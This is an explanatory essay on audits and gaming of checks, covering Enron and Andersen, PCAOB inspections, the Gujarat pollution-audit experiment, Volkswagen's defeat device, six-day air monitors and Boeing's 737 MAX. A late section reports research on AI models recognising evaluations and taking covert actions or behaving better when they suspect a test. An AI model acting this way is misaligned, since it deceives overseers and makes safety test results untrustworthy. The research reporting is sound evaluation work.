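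In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict Andersen without finding that it knew it was doing wrong. The Court did not consider the quality of the audits, and no criminal court ever ruled on it. The reversal came too late to save the firm, most of whose 85,000 employees had never worked on Enron. The trial court had fined Andersen only $500,000, but its clients had left and it had given up its right to audit public companies.

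### Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit regulator

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act six weeks after the jury's verdict. The Act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made independent members of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor. It required audit firms to change the partner in charge of an audit every five years, and chief executives to personally certify their companies' accounts. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them.

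Companies still pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

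PCAOB inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits, every year for firms with more than 100 public clients and every three years for smaller ones. Part I.A of an inspection report lists the most serious findings, which are audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. At the four largest firms, the Big Four, the share of inspected audits with such deficiencies rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB reported a rate of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

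The Big Four's rate then fell to 8% in 2025. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, gives 5% each for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms by size had much higher rates, 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. According to Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, a PCAOB staff report in October 2026 described continued improvement across a broad range of firms.

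The regulator was changing at the same time. It survived a serious attempt to abolish it, and its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman. Canadian Accountant reports that the regulator then lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* qualifies the better results for 2025 by noting that they came with a "mostly reconstituted board and inspection program".

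Penalties became rarer too. According to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026), the SEC and the PCAOB together began 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The PCAOB imposed 98% of its 2025 penalties before Williams resigned.

It is therefore hard to tell whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the odds of the Big Four's improvement happening by chance are 1 in 14,000. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a change in how the PCAOB inspects audits. Inspectors still found faults at BDO and Grant Thornton. They also faulted 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% a year earlier, as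 Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports. If the large firms did better work in 2025, fewer of their clients should later have to correct those accounts.

The deficiency rate has other limits. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk, so their results may not represent a firm's work as a whole or be comparable from year to year. It adds that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. This is correct, although the Center represents audit firms and has an interest in saying so. The rate measures how often auditors lacked evidence for their opinions, not how much fraud they missed.

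### Estimating the fraud that nobody finds

Nobody can count undetected fraud, but Andersen's collapse gave economists a way to estimate it. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen in 2001, and all of them had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had strong reason to look hard for problems, since they might be blamed for any they missed, and journalists and investors were suspicious of former Andersen clients. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared how much old fraud came to light at these companies and at companies that had used other auditors.

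Suppose that investigators expose fraud at nine out of every hundred former Andersen clients and at three out of every hundred other companies. If both groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then investigators normally catch three frauds out of nine. In general,

share of fraud normally detected = rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients.

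The researchers used four measures of misconduct to compare 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, each with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. This misconduct started before anyone expected Andersen to collapse, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it.

| Measure of misconduct | Cases that came to light | Estimated share normally detected |
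|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits by shareholders | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases on accounting | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues put most trust in the two lowest estimates, because a new auditor is more likely to notice false accounts than, say, a secret agreement to fix prices. Combining them gives a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that eventually came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10% committing fraud, whether or not it was ever detected, with an interval of 7% to 14%. The same method gives an estimate of 41% misreporting their accounts in some way beyond clerical error, though much of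 this may have been minor. "Fraud" means alleged fraud, because the companies settled the lawsuits before any court decided whether they had intended to deceive.

The estimates assume that new auditors and journalists found all the fraud at former Andersen clients, and that those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. If the auditors and journalists missed some fraud, the true detection rate is lower than 33%, but if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest to begin with, it is higher. For example, if those clients had been 50% more likely to commit fraud, the same data would imply that investigators normally catch half of it.

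Dyck and colleagues therefore checked whether Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies in 1998 to 2000. They found no sign of this on eight measures, including statistical scores that predict manipulation, or in a separate comparison of companies in Texas. They then repeated the main test for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the two groups. This makes it less likely that the former Andersen clients were simply worse companies.

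The estimate from auditors' discoveries is unstable because it is based on only 21 cases. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises it from 29% to 59%. The estimate from corrected accounts is much more stable, staying between 30% and 40% whichever industry or region is excluded. However, a nervous new auditor may demand corrections that another competent accountant would consider unnecessary, and this estimate would count each of them as misconduct that the old auditor had missed.

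If the chance of detection is one in three, a penalty must be more than three times the gain to deter fraud. Dyck and colleagues also use their estimate to judge whether Sarbanes-Oxley was worth its cost. They calculate that fraud cost American shareholders $254 billion in 2004, while companies spent at most $19.9 billion a year on complying with the Act. The Act would therefore pay for itself if it reduced the share of fraudulent companies from 10% to 9%, but they did not test whether it had. Their data also don't show why so much fraud went unnoticed before 2001. Auditors may have kept quiet to please their clients, or the clients may have hidden the fraud well.

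### The experiment in Gujarat

An experiment on pollution audits could tell these explanations apart, because researchers could measure the pollution themselves. Since 1996 a court order has required heavily polluting factories in Gujarat to submit an environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator every year. Each factory hired a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and wrote a report.

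The regulator considered the audit reports unreliable and barely read them, although the rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams needed qualified scientists and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost up to 40,000 at a textile plant. At these prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

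Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan designed a different system with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it and ran it in 2009 and 2010.

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average, open to bargaining | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
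| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Back-checks on a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus in the second year |

For the back-checks, staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

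Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of factories under the existing system, without telling the auditors in advance. The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the limit, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. Auditors had evidently been inventing numbers low enough to pass. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the factory complied.

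The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some cheating continued. Auditors in the reformed system placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories where it answered to the researchers than at factories that had hired it, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

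The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, a survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this, because only the worst polluters faced much risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. The regulator issued closure warnings or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

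The size of this effect is less certain than that of the effect on reporting. A few factories in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine because those factories had long records of violations. They tentatively value the reduction in pollution at $7,300 per factory, compared with costs of $1,300, but stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

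### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. This was partly deliberate, because a central fund achieves little if factories can still choose a lenient auditor, and a higher fee without checks pays an auditor more for making up numbers. The sample was also too small to test every part separately.

The bonus started a year later than the other reforms, which provides some evidence of its effect. When it began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped in the reformed group and stayed flat in the other group. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time.

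The bonus alone was probably not enough to make auditors report truthfully. The researchers estimated that proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per factory, while moving from the least accurate quarter to the most accurate half earned only 17,500. An auditor who cared only about money from the current audit would have done better by skipping the measurements and accepting the lower fee. Auditors had also reported more truthfully in the first year, before the bonus was introduced. They may have feared that a bad back-check would cost them future work or their licence. This fits the finding that auditors under the existing system reported more accurately after a surprise back-check.

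Choosing auditors at random would be harder in financial accounting, because a new auditor takes a long time to understand a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Their results cover only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. More honest reports might also change little where nobody acts on them, and Gujarat's regulator was unusually willing to punish. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the power or water of about 10% of the factories.

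The Gujarat auditors were also measuring something physical. Two technicians with the same equipment at the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large, consistent gap is good evidence that one of them is cheating. An auditor valuing an unusual financial contract has no instrument to read, and an honest colleague may reach a very different figure. Paying the evaluators of AI models from a common fund would take one part of a set of reforms that worked as a whole and apply it to something much harder to measure.

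### Auditing paperwork instead of conduct

The accounting scholar Michael Power makes a more general objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't observe most of what a large organisation does, so they examine its procedures for supervising itself. The organisation learns which records they want to see and produces them. A hospital may have an approved complaints procedure, trained staff and a complete set of forms, yet treat its patients no better than before. Power calls such audits "rituals of verification". He also thinks that failure rarely discredits them, because people usually respond to a scandal by demanding more auditing.

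In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in audits of companies' environmental and social records, where the standards are often so vague that a certificate is weak evidence of how a company behaves. They expect audits of algorithms to have the same problem unless someone first settles what the auditor must check, who selects and pays her, and who sees the result.

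Power's objection also applies to the PCAOB. Its inspectors mostly read the audit firm's files to see whether they contain enough evidence for the opinion, and they do not re-audit the company. A firm can therefore lower its deficiency rate by doing better audits or by documenting the same audits more thoroughly, and readers can't tell from the published rate which it did.

The best reply to Power comes from Gujarat. Under the existing system, audits were rituals in his sense: certified teams submitted reports in the required format but filled them with invented numbers. The reform kept the format and the auditors, but changed who appointed and paid them and sent someone to check the readings at the chimney. False reports became rare and the worst polluters cut their pollution, so these audits did affect conduct. A regulator can therefore find out whether an audit is a ritual by measuring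 a random sample of the audited conduct again and comparing the results.

This reply is weaker for much of what Power had in mind, such as the quality of teaching or medical care, which have no agreed measure. A regulator can still check some of the facts behind the paperwork, for example by telephoning a random sample of patients recorded as satisfied with how the hospital handled their complaints. It can also have a second auditor repeat the work without seeing the first one's conclusions, but if the two disagree, the regulator will know only that at least one of them is wrong.

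## When the subject knows it is being watched: Volkswagen and scheduled air monitors

The technicians who back-checked the auditors in Gujarat arrived unannounced, so a factory could not clean up before the technicians measured its smoke. Car regulators gave manufacturers far more warning. Before a manufacturer could sell a diesel car in the United States, it had to show that the car met a limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs and help form smog. The car ran on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Regulators published the pattern so that any laboratory could repeat the test and compare results, which meant that Volkswagen also knew exactly what a test looked like.

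### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began to design a diesel engine for stricter American limits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would want to buy. So they wrote software that recognised the official test, ran the emission controls fully during it, and cut them back on the road. The cars then emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. It admitted to about 11 million worldwide, according to DW's *VW exec receives seven-year prison sentence*.

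The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers whose tests exposed the scheme, recalls that the ICCT hoped American diesels would show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. Neither the ICCT nor the engineers were looking for fraud. The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University to do the tests, for about $69,000 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

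For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, on highways and in the hills. They also had two of the cars tested on rollers at a state laboratory. Their report identified the cars only by letter, but WVU Today (2015) later confirmed that the two with the worst emissions were Volkswagens.

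| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (another make) | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route |

The team could rule out some innocent explanations. The engineers scanned the cars' engine computers and found no faults. Cold engines pollute more, but the cars began the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered their emissions. Car C showed that a diesel could meet the limit in much ordinary driving. Driving conditions still mattered. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady speed.

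Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and confined their conclusions to the three cars. That was right, because a gap between laboratory and road results does not show that anyone intended it. The ICCT added the results to a larger road study of 15 cars and 97 trips, which it called the most comprehensive published on the latest diesel cars (ICCT, 2014).

To find the cause, California's air regulator, working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), tested the cars itself and questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months. The company's staff blamed mechanical and technical problems. Volkswagen also issued a software update that it said would improve durability and emissions, but the update made the software better at recognising a test. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the truth to the California regulator on 3 September 2015, and the EPA issued a formal notice of violation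 two weeks later.

The EPA's checks of cars already in use had not revealed the problem, and repeating the official test more often or on more cars would not have helped, because the cars would have kept passing.

### Who answered for it

In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Two settlements from 2016 brought the total to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 for each affected car in the United States. A penalty that large should deter almost anyone who expects to be caught, but the official test gave Volkswagen's managers little reason to expect that.

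Courts took much longer to deal with individuals. In the United States, the engineer James Liang received 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, the former head of Volkswagen's American environmental office, received 84 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. Most of the others whom American prosecutors charged lived in Germany, including Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, whom they charged in 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* says that IAV, an engineering company that helped develop the software, agreed to pay $35 million.

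In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud after a trial of nearly four years. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that the court sentenced Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, to four and a half years in prison and Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer, to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reports that the four consider themselves scapegoats and have appealed.

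The most senior person with a final conviction in Germany is Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. He received a suspended sentence and had to pay €1.1 million. Winterkorn denies any criminal responsibility, and the court has suspended his case because of his health. dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* describes the last large trial in Braunschweig, which opens in November 2026, eleven years after the scandal broke. The trial has six defendants, and hearings are planned until December 2028.

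The plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice also required Volkswagen to hire an independent monitor for three years. The company could propose candidates, but the department chose among them, and Volkswagen promised not to employ the monitor for at least two years afterwards. It therefore had less influence over its monitor than a company has over an ordinary financial auditor. A separate civil settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable instrument that had exposed its cheating.

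### Air monitors that run every sixth day

Investigators eventually got a confession from Volkswagen. Gaming is harder to establish when nobody confesses and many people could be responsible. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) found a way to detect it in the American network of monitors that measure particles in outdoor air.

Most of these monitors draw air through a filter, which staff then collect and take to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites run only one day in six. In 1993 it estimated that such a site costs about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for one that runs every day. The EPA publishes each year's sampling calendar in advance. If a county's readings exceed the national limits, its factories face stricter rules and more inspections, and it can lose federal money for roads.

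To measure pollution when the monitors were off, Zou used a NASA satellite that passes over each area at about 10:30 every morning and estimates the amount of particles in the air from the sunlight they block. He compared monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, roughly the difference between a weekday and a weekend. Pollution was about the same on all five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, when the monitors were on.

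Weather and the working week are poor explanations for this pattern. Weather has no reason to follow the EPA's calendar, and a six-day schedule falls on every day of the week in turn. When Zou controlled for both, the estimate did not change. He then looked for the same gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one:

- Sites that measured particles every day showed no gap between the calendar's monitoring days and other days.
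- More than 800 sites measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar but with no legal limit to meet. They showed no gap either.
- At 490 sites that closed during the period, there had been a gap of about 2.1%, and it disappeared after they closed.

After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have run and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had evidently been cutting their emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to other days.

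The average gap was small. If particles near the ground followed the satellite measure, a monitor running every sixth day would understate average pollution by about 1.3%. But the gap exceeded 7% in months after a county's average for fine particles had passed the annual limit, and it disappeared when the air was well below the limit.

This timing suggests that local governments play a role, because they see the readings and know when a county is in danger, while factories usually do not. Zou found that local governments were about 10% more likely to start a public air-quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy. He estimates that the schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which often run well below capacity and can easily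 shift production by a day. Zou has no direct evidence that officials asked factories to do so.

The satellite measures the whole column of air above a place once a day, while a monitor measures air near the ground over 24 hours. The gap in ground-level pollution over a full day could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.6%. This imprecision does not explain why the gap appears only where a county could face consequences for a monitor's readings.

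A monitor can also miss pollution because someone switches it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

### What a recognisable check measures

Suppose that someone breaks a rule on a share v of the occasions when they believe nobody is checking, and never when they believe somebody is. They recognise a share r of real checks, and they mistake a share f of ordinary occasions for checks. Then

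rate of violations found in checks = v × (1 − r)

rate of violations in ordinary conduct = v × (1 − f).

The two are equal only if r = f, meaning the person suspects a check just as often when there is none as when there is one. Volkswagen's software had an r close to 1 and an f close to 0, so the official test would have found almost no violations whatever the cars did on the road. In a less extreme case, if v is 20%, r is 60% and f is 10%, the checks find violations 8% of the time, but the true rate is 18%. Running more checks of the same kind makes the 8% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 18%.

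Suspicion doesn't distort the measurement if it is equally common everywhere. A driver who expects a speed camera around every corner has a high r and an equally high f, so she always drives slowly and the cameras measure her usual speed correctly. The teachers' cameras in Rajasthan avoided the problem in another way, by recording every school day, which left no unwatched days to compare.

### Random timing, covert measurement and normal use

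The simplest remedy is to make the timing of checks unpredictable. If checks happen every sixth day on a public schedule, violations on the other five days go undetected, and no fine can deter them. If an inspector instead checks at random, with a one-in-six chance each day, a fine of more than six times the gain from a violation is enough to deter it, assuming that every inspection detects a violation. The average number of inspections stays the same.

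Random timing is hard to arrange when each measurement needs a visit and laboratory work, because staff must be ready to travel at short notice. The EPA could draw up a random calendar in advance, but Zou doubts that local governments would keep it secret from polluters. Random timing also doesn't help if the subject can recognise the check once it begins, which is why Volkswagen's cars would have passed a surprise test on rollers as easily as a scheduled one.

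Covert measurement avoids this because the subject does not know it is being watched. The satellite measured air pollution this way, although it was not intended to catch anyone. Covert methods are often less precise. A satellite image, for example, cannot show which factory produced the particles. Secretly observing a person also invades their privacy. If a regulator uses a covert method to impose penalties, it will probably have to explain the method in court, and others can then prepare for it.

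A third option is to measure the subject in normal use, as the West Virginia team did. But ordinary conditions vary. Car A's emissions ranged from 15 to 35 times the limit depending on the route, so a regulator that relied on road tests would have to decide how much extra pollution to allow on a steep hill. With this approach, a fault can also go unnoticed until thousands of people have bought the product.

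Continuous monitoring leaves no unwatched days, but a daily particle monitor costs about twice as much as one that runs intermittently. Running it every third day may be a reasonable compromise. At sites on that schedule, Zou found a pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although he detected gaming at the sites far from a daily monitor.

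A regulator can also combine methods. A standard laboratory test is still the fairest way to compare two cars, provided someone checks that it predicts how they perform outside the laboratory. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for software that recognises a test to its programme.

### Evaluation awareness in AI models

Evaluators of AI models face the same problem. They often invent a situation in which a model could deceive someone or break a rule, then record what it does. Such situations can look artificial, with a tidy story and an obvious temptation. If a model recognises that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness), it may behave better than it would with a real customer.

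Volkswagen's engineers built their test detector on purpose, but an AI model may learn to detect tests without its developer intending it. A language model learns from vast amounts of text, including descriptions of AI tests. If its developer then rewards good behaviour mainly in test-like situations, the model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations. Evidence of evaluation awareness therefore makes a good test result less informative, but it is not evidence of fraud by the developer.

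*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports an early measurement by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they treated the situation as a test and more if they treated it as real. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, but the researchers could not determine how much.

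In early 2026, this problem led Apollo Research to decline to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as a financial auditor can decline to give an opinion. According to the system card, the report that Anthropic published with the model that February, Apollo saw no glaring misconduct in preliminary tests. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought the results would reveal little about the model's real behaviour.

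The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examined whether models working as coding assistants would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could distinguish tests from real use when prompted to. A model may therefore be able to recognize a test even if it doesn't mention one.

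Evaluators can examine a model's internals for suspicion that it does not express. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and found signs that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without writing that it did. Counting only the suspicions that models write down therefore gives a lower bound on r.

Even a perfect measure of r would not be enough to correct a test result. An evaluator would also need f, the share of real conversations that the model mistakes for tests, and users have good reasons not to want strangers reading their conversations to measure it. She would also need to know whether suspecting a test changes the model's behavior. Some models may behave the same either way. Others might behave worse if they suspect a test, because they conclude that the people in the story are fictional and nobody will get hurt, so the test would overstate the danger.

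The remedies also vary in how well they apply to AI models. Random timing does little if a model can recognise a test by its content. Evaluators can build more realistic tests or reuse real tasks, but this takes work, and the next model may notice details that the last one missed. Monitoring real use avoids this problem, and OpenAI found misconduct when it monitored GPT-5.6 Sol's use inside the company. But by then the model, like a car already on the road, can do harm.

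Unlike car regulators, AI researchers can directly alter the subject's belief that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic weakened the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being in a test, and misbehaviour rose somewhat. This is better evidence than a count of how often the model says it suspects a test, because it shows an effect on conduct. But the intervention may also disturb other things in the model, and customers use the model without it.

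## Assigning blame inside a company: Boeing's agreements with the US Justice Department

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to deceive the regulator, whereas a senior pilot at Boeing gave American regulators false information about the 737 MAX airliner before he knew it was false, because colleagues had changed the plane's software without telling him. The changed aircraft software contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Prosecutors, judges and the victims' families have since disagreed about who should answer for the deception and who should supervise Boeing.

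### What each group knew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in a sharp turn at high speed. Boeing corrected this with MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. At first MCAS could act only in that manoeuvre, at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended this speed range down to 0.2 times the speed of sound, so that it included take-off and landing speeds.

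Two groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the aircraft. One judged whether it was airworthy, and the other decided how much extra training 737 pilots would need. Boeing wanted training that a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours, because simulator sessions would have cost airlines far more. According to the facts Boeing admitted in the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), it told the airworthiness group, but not the training group, about the wider range of MCAS.

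Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, whose team dealt with the training group, discovered the change in a simulator on 15 November 2016. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. According to Boeing, both men then concealed what they had learned, and the chief pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of its training report. The FAA required only the computer course, and the airlines' manuals did not mention MCAS.

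### How courts attribute knowledge to a company

American federal courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court upheld this vicarious liability in a railway case in 1909. Prosecutors do not have to show that senior managers ordered the crime or knew about it. Boeing admitted that its two pilots acted within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for Boeing's benefit.

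This rule normally requires at least one guilty employee. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), however, a federal appeals court approved an instruction that jurors could add together what different employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. Under the instruction, if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank counted as knowing both.

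This collective-knowledge doctrine prevents a company from escaping liability by dividing information among departments. But it can also attribute to the company a state of mind that no one in it had. That is a serious problem in fraud cases, where prosecutors must prove intent to deceive. Later courts have mostly refused to find that intent by combining several employees' innocent knowledge.

Before 15 November 2016, Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS worked at low speed, and its pilots knew what they had told the training group. Boeing as a whole therefore had enough information to see that the FAA was misinformed. But prosecutors dated the conspiracy only from November 2016, when they could point to individuals who knew both facts. The charge therefore did not cover the departments' earlier failure to share information, even though there would have been nothing to conceal without that failure.

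### What the directors had to find out

Boeing's shareholders tried to hold its directors responsible for that wider failure. Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, where a court recognised in *Caremark* (1996) that directors have a duty to make sure information about serious risks reaches them. The duty is hard to enforce because shareholders must show that the directors either made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system or had one and consciously ignored it.

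In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed such a claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, seldom discussed safety, and relied on whatever managers chose to report. At that stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so her ruling did not establish that the directors had broken their duty. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021 lends some support to the allegation about the committee, because it lists a permanent board safety committee among the improvements Boeing made after the offence.

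The parties settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The directors themselves paid nothing, which limits how much the case could have deterred anyone.

### Certification by Boeing's own staff

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. These employees had the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits, and Boeing also controlled their careers.

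A panel of international aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly, and found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of these employees. The House transportation committee was harsher in 2020, accusing Boeing of concealment and the FAA of grossly insufficient oversight. It cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation as an effective system.

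Ending delegation would not by itself have prevented the deception in the criminal case, because the FAA's training group already made the decision on pilot training itself and relied on Boeing for information. Within the FAA, airworthiness staff had learned of MCAS's wider range, but the training group had not. In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with a law that requires the FAA to approve the individuals whom manufacturers select for delegated work and lets it penalise supervisors who interfere with them.

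### Three plans for supervising Boeing

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but put the case on hold, and drop it if the company keeps its promises for a set period. Some agreements also require a corporate monitor, an outsider who checks whether the company is keeping those promises and reports to prosecutors or a court. Between 2021 and 2025, the Justice Department negotiated three different arrangements with Boeing.

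| | Deferred prosecution, 2021 | Guilty plea, 2024 (rejected) | Non-prosecution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks compliance | Boeing | An independent monitor | Boeing, with an outside consultant |
| Who chooses the outsider | Nobody | The Department, with a say for Boeing | Boeing, subject to the Department's approval |
| Who receives the reports | The Department | The Department | The Department |
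| What the public can read | The agreement, but not the reports | The agreement and a yearly summary | The agreement, but not the reports |

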